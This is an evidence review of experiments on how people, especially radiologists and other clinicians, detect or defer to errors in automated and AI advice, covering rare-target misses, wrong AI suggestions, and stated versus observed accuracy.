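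The trade-off was steepest where the machine went from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it. Among experiments that included this change, the figure for normal operation rose to +0.68 and the figure for breakdowns fell to −0.90. Judging from the individual results, the −0.90 seems to rest on only two experiments, so it is a weak basis for a design rule. Because all these figures come from rankings, they show how consistently performance rose or fell but don't measure by how much. A drop from 95% to 94% counts the same as a drop from 95% to 40%, provided both are statistically significant.

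AI systems also rarely fail by breaking down completely. The main breakdown measure was how well people took over, whereas a reviewer of AI output usually faces a system that keeps running but produces errors. People may do well at one task and badly at the other. The awareness measure is closer to the reviewer's task because some of the experiments included omission and commission errors in it. Of the eleven experiments that measured awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

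In an experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, people using a high degree of automation were slower to take over when their trust had risen above its usual level. Among the most trusting participants, each extra point on the trust scale went with a delay of nearly ten seconds. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* recently tried to repeat this result and found no effect of trust on the speed or accuracy of takeovers. With a high degree of automation, people who were more engaged in the task than others took over faster, and people with a higher workload took over less accurately. These findings don't directly contradict Bailey's, since Bailey measured whether people noticed failures, but they do make trust questionnaires look like an unreliable way to predict who will cope when a machine fails.

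### Students, short sessions and simple machines

Most participants in this literature were students, including those in all but four of the experiments in the meta-analysis. They faced no consequences for missing a gauge. Under the models of rational checking, someone with nothing to lose should hardly check at all, so the students' error rates may be higher than they would be if lives or jobs were at stake. The pilots' errors suggest that expertise does not remove the problem, but the pilots were also tested in a simulator, where no lives were at stake.

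The sessions lasted minutes or hours. They can show attention fading within a shift, and Bailey and Scerbo's three sessions show some effect of growing familiarity, but no participant built up the months of good experience that a programmer or radiologist might have with a system. The machines' reliability was mostly fixed in advance or switched back and forth on a schedule. The experiments did not test how people respond to a new version that has a famous name and is promoted as better, which is what a reviewer at work is more likely to encounter.

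Skitka's students could also resolve any doubt by glancing at a gauge that was always right. A person reviewing a long legal memo or a large change to a program has no such gauge, and checking may take an hour, so errors in this work should be harder to catch. But a reviewer of documents can usually stop, reread and ask a colleague, and does not have to keep an aircraft on course while doing so. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the other tasks, the problem disappeared. A gauge-watching experiment cannot show which of these differences matters more.

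Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think simple and complex technologies differ in kind, so results from simple ones do not scale up to complex ones. If they are right, we can't use the percentages above to estimate how many errors a reviewer of AI output will miss. The mechanisms could still carry over, but researchers would have to look for them in real review work.

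### Rare targets, with no machine to trust

People also miss rare things when no machine is advising them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search images for target objects, much as airport screeners search X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

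This result counts against the checking models' assumption that rarity does not change the chance of finding an error. Even so, the volunteers would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images if half the images contained targets, but only 3 if 1% did, because targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose only about fourfold. More errors would get past the reviewers of a better AI system through this effect alone only if detection fell much more steeply than it did here.

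Part of the laboratory effect comes from haste. Searchers who almost always answer "nothing there" begin to answer quickly, and sometimes they realise a moment too late that they had seen the target. They caught such mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last answer. This suggests that reviewers may be able to correct some hasty approvals if they can reopen the document, but not if their click sets off an irreversible action.

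Radiologists also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which readers in an ordinary clinical setting missed 30% of a set of cancers, while readers who saw the same cancers in a set where cancer was common missed 12%. The difficulty of the images cannot explain the gap, because the cancers were the same, but people reading a special set presumably know that it is a test and may try harder. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers warns that the cases were chosen for the experiment and do not measure how well the hospital performs. The article also estimates that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. It says people have little voluntary control over the effect, so telling themselves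 that the search is important does not help much.

Whether people spot a target seems to depend on how rare that particular kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players screen luggage. Players found 92% of the more common forbidden items but only 27% of the ultra-rare ones. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, notes that cancer may be present in about one mammogram in a hundred, while a given sign of it is ten times rarer. An AI system's errors also divide into common and rare kinds. If the system is wrong in 2% of its outputs, a reviewer may see wrong dates fairly often but an invented legal precedent only once a year, and she is more likely to miss the precedent.

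*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* tested whether people miss rare targets more often when they watch a continuous display, a task closer to monitoring than judging one picture at a time. When people looked for two features at once, they missed the rarer one more often and were slower to respond when they did see it. General inattention would not produce this pattern, because it would make people miss common and rare targets alike.

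Rarity may also explain some of the effect that the simulator studies attribute to automation. Bailey and Scerbo's most reliable systems also had the rarest failures. In Skitka's experiment the two groups faced identical events, but only 6 in 100 were unannounced for students with the aid, while all of them were unannounced for the others. Some of the gap between 41% and 3% missed could come from that difference rather than from deference to the machine. An experimenter could test this by giving a third group no aid and only six events to catch.

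Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, reproduced the effect in a search for a letter T among Ls, then weakened it by adding trials with known targets throughout the session. Telling people afterwards whether they had been right made little difference, so the extra targets seem to have worked by making targets feel more common. Eye tracking showed that people looked more readily at shapes resembling the extra targets, but did not inspect more items or become readier to report a target. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often that kind appeared in the extra trials.

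This complicates the case for planted errors, which Yin and colleagues proposed as a way to pay reviewers for their effort. Besides motivating reviewers, planted errors might make them better at detecting errors, but mainly errors of the same kind. If an employer plants mistakes taken from an older version of a system, its reviewers may get better at spotting faults that the developer has already removed.

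## Doctors given wrong advice by an AI

A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a mammogram usually has only the same mammogram to check it against, whereas Skitka's students could check a gauge. Medical experiments can test this harder kind of review because the researchers know the right answer, either from later tests or from a panel of senior specialists. In the standard design, clinicians judge a series of cases, each with an AI's suggestion. Some suggestions are wrong, either because the researchers altered them or because they chose cases that a real system had misjudged.

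To measure how wrong AI advice affects doctors' accuracy, researchers have to find out how doctors judge the same cases without the AI. Suppose doctors using an AI are right about 80% of the cases where the AI is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. If they would have scored 65% on both sets without the AI, the right advice raised their accuracy by 15 points and the wrong advice lowered it by 15. But if the second set was harder, and they would have scored 50% on it anyway, the wrong advice did not lower their accuracy.

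### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. In fact the researchers had prepared the suggestions. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast looks, which guides whether a woman needs a follow-up scan or a biopsy. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

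| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column, and the wrong ones probably lowered those in the second, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The columns describe different mammograms, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists reading without the AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication. The first column is therefore not a baseline for measuring the effect of wrong advice.

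The inexperienced radiologists did not accept every suggestion. They rejected about 20% of the correct ones and so got those cases wrong. They also rejected at least 19.8% of the wrong suggestions, and possibly more, because a reader who replaced one wrong category with another still scored as wrong. Over the 40 test cases, the figures imply that they chose the correct category about 62% of the time, against 64% for the moderately experienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so the two less experienced groups would have done better by copying all of them.

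### The same cases with and without the AI

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial AI program and once without. The program marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark.

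Without the program, the three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgments of the spots it had falsely marked. When they could see the marks, they were certain of this in only 7 of 30, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these harmless spots instead of 9. But they found all of the real aneurysms with the program, compared with 69% without it. Many doctors would consider the extra scans worthwhile if fewer aneurysms were missed.

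Kim and colleagues chose scans that the program had marked, correctly or incorrectly, so they did not test what happens when it misses something. A 2026 experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham suggests that such misses are a reason for concern, though many of Kim's readers were not worried about them because they assumed that commercial software must have been tuned to catch nearly everything. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, says that ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial program that marks suspicious regions. On the 14 cancers that the program had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% (about ten cancers) without AI to 39% (between five and six) with it.

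Cameras tracked where readers looked. On these missed cancers, readers looked at 0.44 spots per second with the program and 0.47 without it, and stayed on each for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes are small compared with the drop in detection, which was nearly half. In the economic models of checking, trust only makes people look less, but Chen's figures raise the possibility that some readers looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the program had left it unmarked. However, the figures are averages for a whole mammogram, so some readers could still have skipped the region with the cancer.

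With the program, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the mammograms it had falsely marked, compared with 21% without it. The score shown with each mark may explain this. One normal mammogram had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious in it without the program, but only two did after seeing those low scores.

Wrong advice did less damage in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each looked at three sets of X-rays of arms or hands. They first gave their own answer, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then its diagnosis and percentage confidence. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 sets in the study.

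| Accuracy | Before any AI output | After all AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified, AI right | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% |

Both groups did better overall with this poor system than without it. Having already committed themselves to an answer may have protected them from its errors. The table also shows why a baseline matters. Before seeing any AI output, participants did better on the X-rays that the AI would get wrong than on those that it would get right, so a comparison of right and wrong advice alone would have understated the harm. In Dratsch's experiment, differences between the cases could have distorted the gap in either direction. (Rainey's absolute scores are low partly because 43% of participants took the test on a phone.)

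### Whether expertise protects

Experienced clinicians followed wrong advice less often in all three studies that compared levels of experience. When the AI's suggestions in Dratsch's study were too pessimistic, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on a measure of bias towards the AI, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. Students in Rainey's study said they had changed their minds after 32.7% of the AI's diagnoses, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. The three most experienced readers in Kim's study were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgments, both with and without the false marks.

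Dratsch's very experienced readers were better than the inexperienced ones at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. This matters because a doctor who rejects every suggestion catches all the wrong ones but is no use as a reviewer. The very experienced readers rejected about 18% of the right suggestions, slightly fewer than the inexperienced readers did, and overcame more than twice as many of the wrong ones. In signal detection theory, this is greater sensitivity, not merely a stricter criterion. Kim's experts likewise still found nearly all the real aneurysms with the program, and they read each scan about 23% faster. These results suggest that experts don't resist wrong advice simply because they resist all advice, although Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that the tendency to distrust and override algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

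The protection is far from complete. Dratsch's very experienced readers still chose the wrong category for more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. Kim found no change, but three people and 30 judgments are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The tasks also differ in how easily a reader can settle a doubt. Half of the program's false marks were loops in a blood vessel, which a specialist can recognise by following the vessel through the scan. Choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories takes more judgment, and the mammogram may not settle the question.

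Doctors can also be as good as ever at spotting an AI's errors and still let its findings stand. Two radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel obliged to follow up a spot the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. Another said that a mark unsettles the referring doctors, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

### Credibility, warnings and explanations

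Dratsch's study began with ten correct suggestions to make the system seem credible, and Kim and colleagues began with five correct examples to build trust. Every participant saw these openings, so it is unknown whether they increased later deference. An experiment could test this by giving one group ten correct suggestions and another a mix of correct and wrong ones, then giving both groups the same 12 wrong suggestions.

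Other studies give indirect and mixed evidence. Rainey's participants had not first seen the AI get a run of cases right, and their trust fell during the study, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. Nobody told them which diagnoses were right, so they were presumably reacting to disagreements with their own judgment or to heatmaps that highlighted the wrong places. If so, even brief experience with a system can lower trust in it. Students trusted the AI more and changed their answers more, but they also knew less about X-rays, which alone could explain the extra changes.

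Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tried to change medical AI's reputation directly by randomly assigning radiologists to watch a video about its strengths, its weaknesses or both, or to watch no video. In a companion experiment, some radiologists got no explanation for the AI's suggestions, some got a heatmap, and some got a heatmap and the features that had supposedly led to the suggestion. Across both experiments, 92 radiologists rated both breasts in 15 cases. Eight of the AI's 30 suggestions were wrong, mostly by one category.

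The radiologists tended to follow both right and wrong suggestions regardless of which video or explanation they had seen. This suggests that a warning or a heatmap may not prevent deference, but it is only weak evidence that reputation makes no difference. A general video about AI probably changes a radiologist's beliefs less than months of working with one program would. A senior radiologist also drew the heatmaps by hand, so they could not have exposed a real system's mistakes as a real heatmap might.

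*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice but were told it came from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of weighing a second opinion when one is unsure.

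### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give convincing but wrong reasons for a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six suggestions.

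Across all six cases, physicians given error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, while those given errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors lowered the average even though many physicians did not look at them.

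The trial shows that wrong AI advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. There was also no group without AI, so part of the gap could come from good suggestions helping doctors.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, showed radiologists a model's output without removing its own errors. The 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possibilities, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone, while the other two groups did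 not clearly do better than those working alone.

In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model 30% of the time when they saw its reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time when they saw only its diagnosis. These figures give little support to the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The benefit of the reasoning may have come instead from radiologists accepting more of the model's correct diagnoses. Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, matching a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of judgments, perhaps because a list looks as if someone has already considered the alternatives. However, the model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always the same ones, so a few unusually tempting errors could account for much of the difference.

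### Doctors who give the AI too little weight

Doctors can also do worse by ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a later trial of GPT-4 on patient-care tasks in which physicians improved modestly.

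The most detailed evidence of under-use comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays, with and without seeing an AI's estimates. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the researchers had shown the radiologists its performance figures and 50 examples of its output. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' answers towards them but did not make those answers more accurate on average.

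Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for combining two pieces of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times likelier its output would be if the patient had the disease than if not. In the model, b is the weight a radiologist gives this evidence, and d is the weight she gives her own reading. Both would be 1 if she combined two independent pieces of evidence correctly. The best fit to the radiologists' answers was b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. For example, suppose a radiologist's own reading suggests a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's output is six times likelier if the disease is present. Combined correctly, the two imply a 60% chance, but with the estimated weights she would say 32%.

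Part of this caution is justified, because the AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray and some of the AI's evidence repeats what she has already seen. But the radiologists did not seem to allow for this overlap. A version of the model that assumes they did fits their answers less well, and even in that version they give the AI only about half the weight they should. The mistake did the most damage when the AI was unsure. When it put the chance of disease between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would on average have lowered them. The AI made them more accurate when it was confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

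Agarwal's radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI, so they were not using it to avoid work, whereas Kim's readers were 24% faster with theirs. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which of Agarwal's radiologists would benefit from the AI, which limits what we can conclude from the advantage experts had in the other studies.

Even beginners do not always defer to an AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists each rated 223 breasts, then rated them again four weeks later with the output of a commercial AI. They changed only 9.7% of their 2,230 ratings. Of the breasts that an expert panel considered suspicious, the trainees rated 72.0% as suspicious without the AI and 82.3% with it. The trainees could see their first ratings, which would have encouraged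 them to keep those ratings. No group made a second reading without the AI, so some changes may have come from simply looking again.

A doctor can give an AI too little weight and still follow its errors. If she cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones, and so gives them all the same moderate weight, she will benefit too little from the good ones, and the bad ones will still make her decisions somewhat worse. Persuading her to trust the AI more would help when it is right but do more harm when it is wrong. To do better in both cases, she would have to learn to recognise which suggestions to doubt.

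### What happens when errors become rare

The systems in these experiments were wrong much more often than a good medical AI would be:

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% of test cases | Researchers |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | 27% of suggestions | Researchers |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* | 50% of cases, in one group | Researchers |
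| Kim and colleagues | 50% of scans | Real program, selected scans |
| Chen's team, in AuntMinnie | 47% of mammograms | Real program, selected cases |
| Rainey and colleagues | 43% of X-ray sets | Real AI |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 20% to 35% of cases | GPT-4 |

High error rates let researchers collect enough mistakes from a few hours of a doctor's time, but they may also make doctors more suspicious of the AI. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues kept the rate of wrong suggestions at 27% because they feared that more errors would make radiologists distrust the suggestions entirely. Doctors who rarely see a wrong suggestion might defer more than these participants did. But no mistake in these experiments could harm a patient, and doctors may check more carefully when one could be harmed.

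A better system could leave patients safer even if doctors deferred to it completely. Suppose a program misses 20 of every 100 cancers, and radiologists catch 39% of those, as Chen's readers did. About 12 cancers get past both. If a new version misses only 5, at most 5 can get past both, even if the radiologists catch none of them. But if the new version still misses 15, complete deference would let all 15 through, and patients would be worse off. At a detection rate of 39%, the improvement is certain to make up for any loss of vigilance only if the program's misses fall by at least 39%. Deference does less harm if radiologists were already catching few of the program's misses.

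Large trials confirm that doctors can do better with an AI even when they are susceptible to its errors. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. These totals do not show how often radiologists caught a cancer that the AI had missed.

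When a disease is rare, doctors may also learn to check an AI's warnings more carefully than the cases it doesn't flag. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. Suppose a program marks 95% of the people who have one and wrongly marks 5% of those who don't. Among 1,000 people, it would mark 19 correctly and 49 wrongly, and it would miss one aneurysm among the 932 people it left unmarked. A radiologist using it would often see false marks and learn to question them, but she might go months without learning of a missed aneurysm. Any decline in checking would then be most likely on the unmarked scans, where Chen's readers already did badly. Researchers could test this by showing the same missed aneurysms to radiologists used to a poor program and to others used to a good one. None of these experiments did that. The trial in Pakistan came closest, since one group's advice was more reliable than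 the other's, but the group with the reliable advice had no errors to catch.

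## Experiments with AI advisers of differing quality and reputation

Outside medicine, researchers have given groups of people AI advisers of differing quality and compared how closely each group checks the advice. The best-known of these experiments is in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. He hired 181 freelance recruiters to decide which applicants for a software job to interview, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right decision on each one. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

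Some recruiters worked alone, and the rest had one of three AI advisers, chosen at random. Dell'Acqua told them how often their adviser was right: about 75% of the time, about 85%, or more than 99%. They practised on four applications without AI and eight with it, getting feedback after each, and then judged 32 more without feedback. These are the results for those 32, adjusted for differences between the recruiters:

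| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters challenged the better systems less, as they should have. But the evidence that the 85% AI made them lazy is thinner than the paper's title suggests. They spent only about a second less on each application than recruiters with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they opened just as many sections of it. Recruiters with the weakest AI spent 50% longer on each application than everyone else, so the results may be better explained by a poor adviser making people work harder than by a good one making them lazy.

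Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters did better with the worse AI. When only their decisions were scored, the gap was one percentage point, which could easily be chance. It was larger on a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence in each decision, but still only borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a claim from a popular book on AI that recruiters with the good AI did worse than those with no AI. But in Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with the good AI did slightly better than those with none.

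Collins also points out that the 85% AI, deciding alone, would have beaten the recruiters who used it by about 11 points. Even the recruiters with the near-perfect AI overruled it 15% of the time, and they were nearly always wrong when they did. Dell'Acqua's theoretical model, which predicts that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, assumes that a person who makes an effort always gets the answer right, but these recruiters got 28% of the decisions wrong on their own.

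The accuracy figures hide a more worrying pattern. Dell'Acqua's tables do not give detection rates, but we can work them out, because a recruiter who overrules a wrong yes-or-no recommendation must be right. If p is the AI's error rate and d the detection rate, then

correct decisions − agreement with the AI = p(2d − 1).

The left side is half a percentage point for the 85% AI, which makes d about 52%, and 22 points for the 75% AI, which makes d about 95%. Recruiters would then have missed errors in about 7% of all recommendations from the better AI and 1% from the worse one. Recruiters with the worse AI lost most of this advantage by overruling 31% of its correct recommendations, while those with the better AI overruled 22%.

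This looks like the outcome that critics of human oversight fear, but there is reason to be careful with it. A 95% detection rate is suspiciously high for people who were wrong so often unaided, and it depends on small differences between estimated averages. The two AIs also made mistakes about different applicants, so the weaker AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

The experiment also cannot show whether recruiters responded to the AI's real quality or to its reputation. Dell'Acqua told recruiters with the better AI that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and told those with the worse AI that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suggests giving the better AI the worse one's description to see whether the effect disappears. He suspects that the wording mattered but the percentages did not.

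### When only the claimed accuracy changes

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether a model's stated accuracy affects how much people trust it. The researchers asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in speed dating would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a computer model's prediction, and could then switch to it. Some people were told nothing about the model's accuracy, and others were told that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. They picked 40 cases on which all four models made the same predictions, so people saw the same advice whatever accuracy they were told.

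Participants who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than those who were told 60%, 70% or nothing. The effect was modest, with the stated accuracy explaining about 6% of the variation in how often people switched after first disagreeing with the model. Halfway through, everyone saw on screen that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far, and after that the stated accuracy explained only 1.4%.

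A second experiment, with 757 people, compared claimed accuracies of 60% and 90%. When people learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the claim. When people learned that it had been right every time, those who had heard the lower claim still followed it less. A poor record seems to offset a high claim more easily than a perfect record offsets a low one, though a wider gap between claims, 50% against 90%, still had an effect after a poor record.

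The third experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of a good record. In the first half, 1,042 people each saw a model that was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time. In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of them right. People who had seen a more accurate model in the first half followed these predictions more often. The quality of the current advice and the difficulty of its errors were the same for all groups, so neither can explain the difference.

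People in this experiment drew a sensible conclusion from experience, and it misled them only because the model then got worse. The same could happen to reviewers whose system does well on routine work and is then given harder cases. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach counted how often people followed the model overall, without separating out the four wrong predictions in the second half, so their results do not show how many more errors people would miss after seeing a perfect record.

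In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) also showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. This confidence affected how accurate people believed the model to be, but the model's claimed and observed accuracy generally had more effect on whether they followed it. In the supplementary results, claimed accuracy explained 3.5% of the variation in how much people said they trusted the model, but less than 1% of the variation in how often they agreed with it or switched to its answer. A rise in stated trust may therefore overstate the change in reviewers' behavior.

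He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used familiar comparisons to help people understand an AI system's stated accuracy. The comparisons could improve understanding, but people who understood the accuracy better did not necessarily rely on the system more appropriately or make better decisions with it.

### Seeing the system fail

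More recent studies let people judge a system from its mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which paid them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The auction's rules made it best for them to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

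The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. A risk-neutral participant who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents rather than 6. Participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, so they may also have doubted their own skill. That would lower the bids but doesn't obviously explain why the error rate affected them so little.

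Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to damage the tool's reputation more than failures on complicated ones. Current AI systems often fail at things people find easy while succeeding at things they find hard, and such failures might be a useful warning. But the average bid to use the tool was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complicated ones, a difference that could be chance. If this holds elsewhere, an occasional mistake on an easy task will not do much to keep reviewers alert. However, the bids measure only whether people would use the tool, and people willing to use a tool may still check its work.

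*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) used a quiz tournament to observe when people let an AI answer for them and when they accept its advice. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, competed with help from 16 AI agents whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. The players knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp", so no agent could benefit from a famous model's reputation. On some questions, an agent could answer for its team without review unless the team muted it, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. On other questions, the players gave their own answer, saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then decided what to submit.

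An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was "Christ", and its teammates immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on. However, 73% of the muting decisions came later than was ideal, often after the agent had already lost the team points.

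When the players could see the agents' answers, they erred more often by rejecting correct suggestions than by accepting wrong ones. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion and were misled by a wrong one 1.7% of the time. Teams were especially likely to reject a correct answer when one of the two agents agreed with their own wrong answer, failing to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. A second AI can therefore make reviewers less likely to notice a mistake they have already made themselves.

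These players were experts, enjoyed the game, and soon found out whether each answer was right. Their error rate also fell from 28% to 18% across the rounds. They are probably close to the best case for learning how far to trust an AI. However, the teams chose their own agents, so comparisons between good and bad agents are less reliable than they would be with random assignment.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

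Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people treat a language model's wrong answers when they could work out the right ones themselves. Participants faced seven short puzzles, each with an intuitive wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. They could ask OpenAI's GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to the rest, with a short rationale each time.

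In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who consulted the model followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own without evaluating it. But the 80% figure overstates the harm, since many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without the model. People with no AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to the model solved 71% when its answer was right, a gain of 25 points, and 32% when its answer was wrong, a loss of 14 points. Access to the model therefore slightly improved people's results overall, even though it was wrong half the time. If people had behaved in the same way, a model that was right only 40% of the time would still have helped a little.

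Access to the AI also raised people's confidence by about 12 percentage points. People who by chance received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. Shaw and Nave found that people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, although this correlation does not show that trust was the cause.

Another of their experiments gave some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the AI:

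| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected its wrong answers | 20% | 42% |
| Rejected its right answers | 12% | 8% |

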